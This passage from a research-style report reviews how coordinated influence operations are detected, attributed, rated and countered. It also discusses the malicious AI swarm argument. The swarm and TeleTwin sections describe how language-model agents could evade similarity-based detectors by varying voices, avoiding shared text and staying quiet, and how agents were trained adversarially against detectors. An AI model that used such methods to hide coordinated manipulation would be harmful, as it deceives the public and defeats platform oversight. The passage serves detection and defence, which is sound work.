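Looking for accounts that resembled many others, even weakly, raised precision by 0.42 on average while finding about as many of the operations' accounts. This is probably because an ordinary user's account may closely resemble one other by accident but is unlikely to resemble fifty.

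No single trace worked for every country. The table shows what share of each operation's accounts appeared in the network built from each trace.

| Operation | Same links | Same retweets | Similar text | Same hashtag sequence | Rapid retweets | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77% | 58% | 32% | 17% | 12% | 84% |
| Cuba | 44% | 94% | 73% | 82% | 71% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 89% | 76% | 81% | 70% | 11% | 96% |
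| Iran | 61% | 62% | 64% | 25% | 22% | 87% |
| Russia | 94% | 59% | 90% | 60% | 34% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 91% | 85% | 77% | 38% | 61% | 96% |

Ordinary users also appear in these networks, so an account's presence in one is only a reason to look further. Combining the five networks gave an AUC of about 0.83 without labelled examples. A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. When Luceri and colleagues pooled the data from all six countries, precision was still 0.95, but the classifier missed 30 per cent of the operations' accounts.

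These figures may be somewhat inflated. The archive contained everything the operations' accounts had tweeted but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user, and an account with a longer record has more chances to resemble others. The archive also included only those operation accounts that Twitter had already caught.

Newer detectors often score higher. *ALETHEIA* (2025) combines language features with a graph neural network, a model that learns from how accounts are connected, and reports average F1 scores of 96.4 per cent on Reddit operations and 97.9 per cent on X. Text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a post's meaning, have done less well alone. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) found that the performance of networks based only on embeddings levelled off well below that of the best methods on an Iranian and a Chinese operation.

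Scores like these can fall sharply on a new operation. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested detectors that used a post's text, its spread or both, including some built on BERT, an early language model. Their average F1 score was between 0.84 and 0.92 when they were trained and tested on the same state's operations, but between 0.52 and 0.55 when they were tested on a different state's. The detectors had mostly learned one operator's habits, and their scores fell even though nobody in the archived data was trying to evade them. A platform that wants to catch the next campaign should therefore pay more attention to results on operators the detector has never seen.

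An account's behaviour may be more stable than what it posts. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, using only their sequences of actions. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 91.4 per cent from an account's first three actions, compared with 74.2 per cent for text embeddings. The advantage over text shrank to under four points with full histories. The Russian accounts tended to open several new threads in quick succession, whereas new users usually begin by replying to other people. The data come from a single operation between 2015 and 2018, so these habits may not help identify accounts today.

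Timing patterns learned on one platform can even help detect accounts on another. For *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the timing and types of actions in four Twitter operations, then applied them to Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94, while detectors based on content fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 across the two. Most of the models' performance came from the time of day when accounts were active, because the people running them worked shifts. But accounts in another operation were active at the same hours, so the pattern can suggest that an account belongs to an operation but not which one.

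### Ordinary groups that look coordinated

Many honest people leave the same traces as an influence operation, often because they coordinate openly. Fans of a band may agree to post the same hashtag when a single comes out. Activists send supporters a slogan and a link, and news alerts prompt thousands of people to share one headline within minutes.

Pacheco and colleagues studied tweets around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster they found on one day contained 404 accounts, which had all used an app called Backfire Trump that tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. The software had correctly detected coordination, but the people using the app were campaigning for stricter gun laws. Share buttons on news websites cause a similar problem because they put identical text into everybody's posts.

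Companies that run several accounts can look suspicious too. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) searched X, Facebook and Telegram for coordination before the 2024 US election. Their text-based test flagged 16 Facebook accounts, and a manual check found that all were associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. A platform that acted on these flags automatically would have punished a news organisation for posting its own stories.

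The same study also found that coordinated channels made up about 1 per cent of the Telegram channels in the data but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. None of these channels had a declared affiliation with a media organisation. This pattern is suspicious enough to investigate further, but the researchers had no confirmed list of operators to check the channels against.

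The accounts that Cinus and colleagues found through links also barely overlapped with those they found through similar text (1.3 per cent on Telegram, 0.5 per cent on X and none on Facebook). They take this to mean that different groups use different tactics, as earlier research had found. It could also mean that one of the tests flagged mostly innocent accounts.

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) also found in controlled tests that classifiers were less accurate on a campaign or a legitimate community that was missing from their training data. The researchers intended the results as evidence for human analysts, which is a sensible use.

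Reviewers can rule out many false alarms by checking whether the accounts disclose their connection. Combining different kinds of evidence also helps, since fans may share a hashtag but are unlikely to share a phone number. Even so, accounts run by influence operations are so rare that most flagged accounts may be innocent.

### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues warned that tests based on similarity could fail against a new kind of operation, the malicious AI swarm. One of the 22, Filippo Menczer, had helped develop the procedure that Pacheco and colleagues described. The researchers define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared objective in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little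 human oversight and can work across platforms.

One argument is that language models could help coordinated accounts evade detectors, which look for accounts too similar to be independent. Earlier networks were similar because they relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. A language model can try many messages and spread whichever does best. It can also give every account its own slang, interests and posting rhythm, and keep track of what each has said. If the accounts no longer resemble each other, a test for similarity won't detect them.

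Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination. They see detectors as a way to make operations more expensive and more likely to be exposed, and they expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements.

Agents that work towards one goal still have something in common when their writing styles differ, because they have to promote the same candidate or attack the same person. In simulations by Orlando and colleagues, agents given only a shared goal produced much more similar text than ordinary agents did (a similarity score of 0.89 against 0.62).

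### What varied voices hide

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) provide the closest test of the argument in *TeleTwin*. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added invented campaigns written by a language model to this collection, without posting anything on Telegram. The fake channels imitated the style of real ones and posted mostly ordinary news, with occasional messages promoting a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

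| Trace | AUC when the campaign leaves this trace | AUC when the campaign avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Close timing | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Same links | 1.00 | No better than chance |

These results support Schroeder and colleagues. Each traditional test detected one kind of campaign very well but was useless against another, and a language model makes it easy to avoid posting identical text.

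By contrast, a multilingual embedding model that compared the meaning of posts identified every campaign that promoted its story frequently, with an AUC of 1.00. It did so even when each channel restated the claim in its own voice, and when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The embedding model did poorly at detecting quiet campaigns, which posted about their story less often and made vaguer claims. The AUC was still 0.87 when these channels wrote in distinct voices, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none of the fakes. Some real channels resembled each other even more than the fake ones did. An operator may have to stay this quiet to remain hidden. People would then see the message less often, although the operator could make up for some of that with more accounts or more time.

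With the threshold set to find 80 per cent of the fake channels in quiet campaigns, the embedding model also wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of the real channels, or roughly 30 real channels for every eight fakes.

The errors were spread very unevenly across groups of channels. The model flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A test based on shared words had a different bias. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, it flagged five of the only eight Israeli channels in the data (62.5 per cent). Channels that relayed the same news agencies or echoed each other were most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Some of the flagged channels may really have been coordinating, but this can't be checked because nobody has a reliable list of Telegram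 channels that do.

The inserted campaigns followed fixed plans, could not react to being noticed, and had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. A true swarm would probably be harder to find than these campaigns were.

Tian and Rizoiu address part of this gap in their work on adaptive operations. They trained simulated agents to evade a detector while training the detector to catch them, then trained a new detector on the resulting agents, from the easiest to the hardest. Compared with a detector trained only on archived campaigns, the new one missed 65 per cent fewer of the adaptive agents at a similar rate of false alarms. On real operators not in its training data, its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.62.

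Agents that learned to seek engagement became easier to catch, because they took up the fast, emotional retweeting typical of old campaigns. But agents trained to attract engagement before they learned evasion kept their advantage in engagement afterwards, so operators may not always have to choose between reaching people and staying hidden. The engagement was only a model's prediction, so nobody knows how real people would have responded.

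### Timing and infrastructure

Varying the text that accounts post does not change when they are active or the infrastructure they run on. Activity during office hours exposed the Internet Research Agency, whose staff worked shifts. A fully automated swarm would not have to keep such hours. In the published cases, though, people still set the aims and often reviewed the output, so the timing of activity may still partly follow their working hours.

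Groups of accounts can also show patterns that no single account does. Tian and Rizoiu studied 938 Telegram channels and found that those forwarding the same sources also published original posts in the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would explain. Each channel looked normal on its own. However, the channels were unlabelled, and some may have been reacting to the same news.

Better writing doesn't hide shared infrastructure either. Shared hosting helped Anthropic trace the French advertising agency's news sites, and platforms can similarly look for accounts that share IP addresses or contact details. Outside researchers usually can't, so they would lose track of a swarm that left few public traces before platforms did. An operator can buy separate infrastructure for each account, but this brings back some of the costs that language models were supposed to remove.

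### What has appeared so far

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of swarms, such as memory and consistent personas, are emerging, but that nobody has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Of the cases described earlier, the commercial service that had Claude run political personas comes closest to a fully autonomous swarm, but people still set its objectives.

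Doubts based on technical ability are less convincing than they were when the *Science* article appeared, because Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored close to the maximum in Anthropic's campaign test.

Social networks built for AI agents give some idea of how agents behave in large numbers. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined 228,684 posts made over 17 days on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post and talk to each other. It found coordinated campaigns that produced thousands of posts within minutes. Even a simple timing test should catch such bursts, which are the opposite of the patient, varied swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

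Agents may also grow more alike as they interact. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that text from agents on another such network became easier to identify as machine-written over time, perhaps because they reinforced each other's style. The agents did not become more varied on their own, though a swarm's operator could try to vary them.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, but TeleTwin shows that such tests can mislead. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The embedding model that had found every frequent campaign in the real data did little better than chance in the simulation (AUC of about 0.6). The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as strongly as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Researchers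 can avoid this problem by inserting simulated campaigns into real data, as the same study did.

Real platforms could develop the same problem if enough honest users let chatbots write their posts. An operation could then become harder to find without changing its own behavior, because honest users' posts would sound more alike.

A campaign's own accounts are also harder to identify once it has persuaded other people. Some of the simulated ordinary channels began repeating the campaign's story in their own words after seeing it, and the embedding model then flagged many of them as members of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at the accounts' histories and at who influenced whom to separate an operation from the people it has persuaded.

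The lack of a confirmed swarm is only limited evidence that none exists, because a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues fear would not appear in researchers' data.

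## Attributing an operation and rating its reach

Once investigators know that a group of accounts is acting together, attribution means finding out whether one operator controls all the accounts, who that operator is, what organisation they work for, and whether a client or government ordered the work. Investigators may be almost certain that one operator controls the accounts but have no idea whether anyone else ordered the work.

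### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Technical evidence, such as shared servers, IP addresses and registration records, is good for linking accounts and websites to each other but less useful for identifying people, because operators use VPNs and buy accounts from strangers. OpenAI found that "Kenya Watchtower", a Facebook page that posted material from the Russian operation "No Bell", had originally been called "Farmtown5" and had apparently come from an unrelated supplier. Tracing the page to its creator would probably have led to the wrong person.

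Behavioural evidence includes an operator's language, working hours and habits. One group of ChatGPT users drafted emails to American officials and analysts on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They typed in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China but not of Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland office hours. These patterns are decent evidence of where they were but weak evidence of who employed them. Political sympathies are even weaker evidence of who is behind an operation. The man in Bangladesh who automated fake news favoured the Awami League in everything he produced, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded him.

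Internal documents can show how an organisation works. The operators of Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the centre rather than just working there or observing it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). But such documents can also contain boasts and mistakes, so investigators look for outside confirmation. The Chinese user who asked for help against Sanae Takaichi described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognised the phrase from the logo of a site it had already linked to Spamouflage, which Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The match isn't conclusive, because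 anyone could have seen the logo.

Financial records can connect a named person to a service, as the ChatGPT and Claude invoices did for Artur Tevosyan. They are also some of the best evidence of who commissioned an operation. But a model provider usually sees only its own customers' payments, not the client's payments to the operator, and it can't compel banks to hand over those records as prosecutors can.

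Investigators express their remaining doubt with words such as "likely". OpenAI wrote that parts of "Trolling Stone", the campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other parts "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent, but a company may not mean exactly the same.

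An investigator can be confident about one claim in a case and unsure about another. OpenAI said that Dark Clark's operators were Russian but did not name an agency. According to Johnson, it noted that they asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. They may have worked for Politology, but a rival or a contractor seeking its business could have asked just as much.

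### Seventy news sites and a missing client

The network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, shows how far evidence can support an attribution. The network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the material. Anthropic published several clues to the network's origin, most of which could have another explanation, possibly an innocent one, if considered alone.

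| Clue | What it supports | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 | The sites were one project, probably based in France | A publisher may launch many sites at once, and a VPN can disguise a location |
| All the sites shared a deployment identifier, a label for the software installation that served them | One account ran them | A web contractor may host sites for unrelated publishers |
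| Sites published near-identical articles within three minutes | The articles came from a common source | Independent newspapers often run the same agency story |
| Most of the commenting accounts appeared in June and July 2025, when the sites did | The promotion was part of the same plan | Someone bought a batch of new accounts separately |
| The network rewrote the same story with opposite political slants | The motive was commercial | One owner wanted readers from every political side |

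The deployment identifier is the most important clue because whoever controls a single deployment can usually change everything on it. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, since thousands of unrelated websites may use the same one at a large hosting company. The sites also published articles within three minutes of each other, which confirms that they worked together and did not merely share a technician. The bylines belonged to journalists who didn't exist, which is hard to reconcile with 70 independent newsrooms. Together, these clues make a very strong case for a single operator.

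The evidence that LKM was that operator is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's case study names the company but does not explain what connected it to the Claude account. The connection may rest on customer details that Anthropic can't publish. Other researchers can check the domains and compare the articles, but they have to trust Anthropic's identification of the company.

The client remains unknown. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. The network published 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government's position on Rwanda and on mineral deals. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to Congo, and the network's Congo page was the most popular in the operation.

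Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but 318 articles are less than 4 per cent of the total. The early followers are better evidence, since they suggest the operator cared about this audience from the start. Even so, the Congolese government, a mining company and a wealthy supporter could all want the same articles. To choose between them, investigators would need a contract, a payment or instructions. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work and could not confirm who commissioned it.

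### How far an operation spreads

Investigators commonly rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Ben Nimmo designed the scale before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories are based on whether material spreads beyond the community, platform or medium where it started.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan political posts, which stayed within one cluster of accounts |
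| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or several communities on one platform | The French-based network |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar, at the top end of the category |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The operation in the Central African Republic, through daily FM radio |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, a call for violence or other concrete action | None of the operations above |

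Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR attributes its wide reach to the Polish politician's response to the school event in Peru. Johnson also points to fact-checks and official denials. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it.

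A 5 seems right. The schools were following a fake instruction and the story spread only afterwards, so the school event doesn't seem to be the concrete action that Category 6 requires. The case for a 6 would be much stronger if Poland had adopted the entry ban that the politician suggested.

None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly for their internal reports, so the case does not show that better models have made operations more effective.

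Rating an operation's reach depends on attribution, because an investigator has to know which accounts belong to the operation to tell whether its material has spread beyond them. Several X and Telegram accounts posted comments that a Rybar user had generated with ChatGPT, but none had a declared connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not confirm how they got the text. If Rybar secretly ran all of them, some of the apparent spread came from the operation itself. Anthropic had a similar problem with the fake news operation in Bangladesh. It rated the operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on many channels, but it could not identify all the channels that carried the operation's output.

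The categories also don't measure the size of an audience. OpenAI put Trolling Stone at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar has a large following on Telegram but got a 3 because OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets amplify the material. The China-origin operation "Sponsored Discontent" got a 4 for articles it placed in Latin American media, possibly by paying, although OpenAI could not establish how many people engaged with them.

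This complicates OpenAI's finding, across 30 operations, that those placing material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. The pattern is probably real, since an outlet brings its own readers. But using the ratings as proof would be partly circular, because a single article in a mainstream outlet is enough for a rating of 4, even if almost nobody reads it.

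### Six posts from one prompt

The Rybar case also offers a natural comparison between the effect of a text and that of the account that posts it. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

| | Followers in January 2026 | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed post | More than 600,000 | More than 150,000 |
| Least-viewed post | 827 | 57 |

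The first post got about 2,600 times as many views as the second, from an account with about 725 times as many followers. The first got roughly one view for every four followers, while the second got one for every 15. The number of followers therefore accounts for most of the gap, but not all of it. X's recommender system may have promoted the first post further, or the smaller account's followers may have been inactive.

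OpenAI reasonably concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The comparison is useful because the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, which rules out a better model or prompt as the explanation. But it is not a controlled experiment, because the tweets had different wording and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. A better test would have each account post several of the texts in random order, which only the operator could have done.

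View counts can also be false. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. In the "High Five" operation, many of the TikTok comments appeared on five channels that the operators ran themselves, and OpenAI warned against taking the figures at face value. CyberScoop notes that engagement from third parties is an imperfect but important sign of impact.

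### What a rating leaves out

The Breakout Scale does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. A politician who responds publicly to a false story moves it into Category 5, whether they believe it or condemn it. The campaign for Călin Georgescu in Romania would arguably be in Category 6, because a court annulled an election partly over it, but nobody has shown how many votes it changed. Persuasion trials can measure changes in belief, but usually not in the audience a real operation reached.

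Harassment can do serious harm without spreading. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case reported that operators had spread false news of the death of Jie Lijian, a dissident, by posting many copies of a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Such material did circulate in August 2023, and OpenAI found activity resembling the campaign but could not attribute it directly. Another target, Hui Bo, allegedly received abusive replies that provoked him into arguing back, and the operators then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. The user claimed that X restricted Hui Bo's account as a result. A campaign against one person could remain in Category 1 and still drive its target off the internet, so investigators should report harm to individuals separately.

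A rating can easily miss slow effects because it describes only what investigators have seen by a certain date. Anthropic says it disrupted the French-based network before the network could build a real audience, so the ban may partly explain the low rating. But the sites were publishing by September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so they had nearly three months or more to find readers and mostly failed. The operators also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which may take longer to have an effect.

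### Whether to expose an operation

Publishing a report can give an operation the attention it failed to get on its own. A rating helps a little, because it indicates to journalists how small the operation was. PC Gamer covered the Chinese posts about data centres under a headline saying that they had achieved basically nothing. Other outlets credited the same posts with achieving far more, so a low rating does not guarantee careful coverage.

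A high rating can help the operators. Dark Clark's staff already claimed other people's successes in their reports, and they can now show their superiors that OpenAI considers theirs the widest-reaching operation it has found. Operators also learn from detailed reports which mistakes gave them away. If the attribution is wrong, an innocent company may lose its customers without being able to examine the private records behind the accusation.

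However, withholding findings about an operation leaves its targets undefended. Editors can't reject an invented journalist they believe is real. *Middle East Monitor* published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Iranian operation, and has since taken down their author pages, according to NPR. The local researchers at the Social Research Center had a strong interest in knowing who employed them. Public reports also help other investigators. Anthropic's account of its influence-as-a-service case allowed OpenAI to connect the operation to an actor it had already banned.

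Low reach alone doesn't justify keeping quiet about an operation. Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them. That is a stronger argument for continued monitoring than for publishing every case, since investigators can warn platforms and victims privately. They have most reason to go public when they can't identify everyone who needs the warning.

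Few people seem to have read the French-based network's articles, for example, but an editor or a chatbot searching for news about Congo could still find one and mistake it for local reporting. Anthropic published a sample of the network's domains, so editors and search companies can recognise those sites and look for similar ones.

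## Choosing a platform response

A platform that finds an influence operation can delete its accounts, reduce how many people see its posts, or leave the posts up and give readers more information. It can also make it harder for operators to share material, earn money or open new accounts. These measures fail in different ways and harm different people when the platform is wrong.

### Removing networks

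When a platform removes an operator's accounts, the operator also loses the followers those accounts had gathered. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) confirms that the company still acts on behaviour, not content, whether the operator is foreign or domestic. Google, which owns YouTube, also removes domestic networks. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists five campaigns in April that used a total of 1,419 YouTube channels to support Indian political parties, and 157 channels in May that supported an American party.

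Other removals depend on what a post contains. Before Israel's October 2026 election, TikTok deleted more than 45,000 videos under its election rules, as well as 1,431 impersonation accounts, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026).

X told British MPs that it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). TikTok's American business removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked another 64.8 million from being created. Both TikTok figures rose from the previous quarter, but Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, points out that this could mean either more spam or better detection. Totals like these also don't show how many fake accounts the platform missed.

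In late 2025, as part of an annual test at a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought likes, comments, shares and views for harmless posts of their own. They tracked the 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this engagement (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026).

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
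|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The platforms removed 50 per cent of the accounts on average, compared with 13 per cent in 2024. But deleting an account doesn't always delete its likes, so a post can stay artificially popular after the accounts that liked it are gone. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers reported but left similar activity on other posts, which suggests that it could identify the fakes but wasn't routinely looking for them. These were cheap commercial accounts, and carefully built personas are probably harder to catch.

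Operators also come back after platforms act against them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has fought since 2022, went quiet on Meta's services in late January 2026. It returned in March to target Hungary before an election, and its operators have since added smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," Meta concludes. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia. About two weeks later, Graphika found Spamouflage accounts posing as American voters on X, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

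Removing accounts still has some value, because an operator that keeps losing them struggles to build an audience. Meta says its systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. One network that Meta removed, run by the campaign's operators, had only about 1,300 followers on its Facebook pages.

Mistaken removals hurt real people whose accounts are wrongly grouped with fake ones. The Chinese accounts that posted about data centres on X amplified material from genuine Americans, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. A careless search for connected accounts could have included those Americans. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake. That figure covers posts of every kind, and investigators presumably take more care when removing whole networks.

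### Lowering rank and slowing sharing

A platform can stop recommending a post without removing it, so followers still see it but few other people do. Google does something similar to websites by making them ineligible for Google News and for Discover, its feed of suggested articles. In May 2026, it did this to 22 sites in a pro-Chinese campaign and 16 in a pro-Russian one. People can still reach the sites through links on other services.

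Facebook told its fact-checking partners in 2017 that lowering the rank of a story rated false cut its later views by 80 per cent. It added that a rating commonly took more than three days, by which time most of the story's eventual viewers had already seen it. Lowering a story's rank has the same weakness against any campaign that the platform notices late.

When a platform wrongly demotes a post, the author may just think nobody is interested in it, and so may never complain. TikTok sensibly lets people appeal when it makes their content ineligible for recommendation.

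Slowing sharing places a small restriction on all users rather than a severe one on a few. In October 2020, Twitter began asking users to add a comment before they retweeted, and sharing fell by 20 per cent. It dropped the prompt after two months, partly because many of the added comments were a single word. WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages that had already been forwarded many times, and reported a 70 per cent drop in such messages. Both figures come from the companies and cover true messages as well as false ones. Such limits would also slow emergency warnings and corrections, and an operator with hundreds of accounts could work around them.

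### Labels on AI content

TikTok, YouTube and Meta require people to disclose realistic AI-generated video, and they add some labels themselves using provenance data. TikTok will also test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). An operator can choose not to disclose, so the labels appear mainly on posts by honest users and on content from tools that mark their output.

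Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants trusted a headline less when it was labelled as AI-generated, even if it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect. But in a trial by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), AI-written policy arguments shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by about 9.7 points on average, and telling them that an AI wrote the arguments made no significant difference. These findings are compatible, because a reader can doubt a labelled news report but still find a labelled argument convincing.

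AI labels can harm people whose work is genuine. In 2024, photographers complained that Instagram had labeled real photographs "Made with AI" after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

Labels can also make unlabelled content more credible, which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 per cent of false headlines. When some headlines had warnings, people were willing to share 16.1 per cent of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2 per cent of those without one. They seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the headlines without warnings.

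If a platform labels a share *q* of false headlines, and these rates hold, people would share

16.1*q* + 36.2(1 − *q*)

per cent of false headlines overall. This is below 29.8 only when *q* is more than about 0.32, so a platform that labelled fewer than a third of false headlines would make the problem worse. The real threshold is probably lower. Warnings were common in the experiment, and a missing warning means less on a platform where hardly anything has one. AI labels could have a similar effect, by making an unlabelled fake video look like a real one.

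### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Until 2025, Meta paid independent organisations in the United States to check posts. It added a warning to posts they rated false and ranked those posts lower. In January 2025 it announced the end of the American programme, which closed that April. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The company also said its moderation as a whole made too many mistakes.

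Fact-checkers replied that they only rated posts and that Meta decided what happened to them afterward. Many critics saw the change as a concession to Donald Trump, who was about to become president again. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably".

Warning labels appear to work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and sharing by 24.7 per cent. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were still 12.9 and 16.7 per cent. But these experiments can't show whether fact-checkers chose their targets fairly, which was a large part of Meta's complaint.

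Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system that Twitter developed. Users write short notes on a post, other users rate them, and the platform displays a note only if people who normally disagree both find it helpful. X's basic model predicts each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software learns from past ratings. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X generally requires *i*ₙ to reach 0.40.

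Suppose that eight out of ten raters lean the same way politically. If 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others like a partisan note, its overall approval is 74 per cent. A neutral note that 65 per cent of each group likes has 65 per cent approval. A simple vote would rank the partisan note higher, but the model attributes most of that note's approval to shared viewpoint and ranks the neutral note higher. This also makes notes harder to manipulate, because an operator would need accounts with a convincing history on both sides.

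Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts of a post on X fell by about 46 per cent after a Community Note was attached. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

NewsGuard found that 93.1 per cent of the posts it identified with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the rate may not apply to all election falsehoods. Still, a low rate is consistent with the design of notes, because a system that waits for agreement will be slowest on the divisive subjects that operators prefer. Notes also do little against astroturfing when the posts contain opinions and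 no false claims.

The same elections were the first nationwide American vote in which Meta's notes were used. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on politicians' posts, though not all of them were fact-checks. Covering politicians is an improvement on Meta's old programme, which generally exempted their posts. But a note doesn't lower a post's ranking, so the post can keep spreading through recommendations.

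X has let AI systems draft Community Notes since July 2025, but human raters still decide which ones to display. AI drafting should help with obscure posts that no volunteer has time to research. It can't create agreement between hostile groups, and too many drafts could overwhelm the raters. A fluent but wrong note could also damage an honest author if raters on both sides fail to check its sources.

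### Location, payment and proof of personhood

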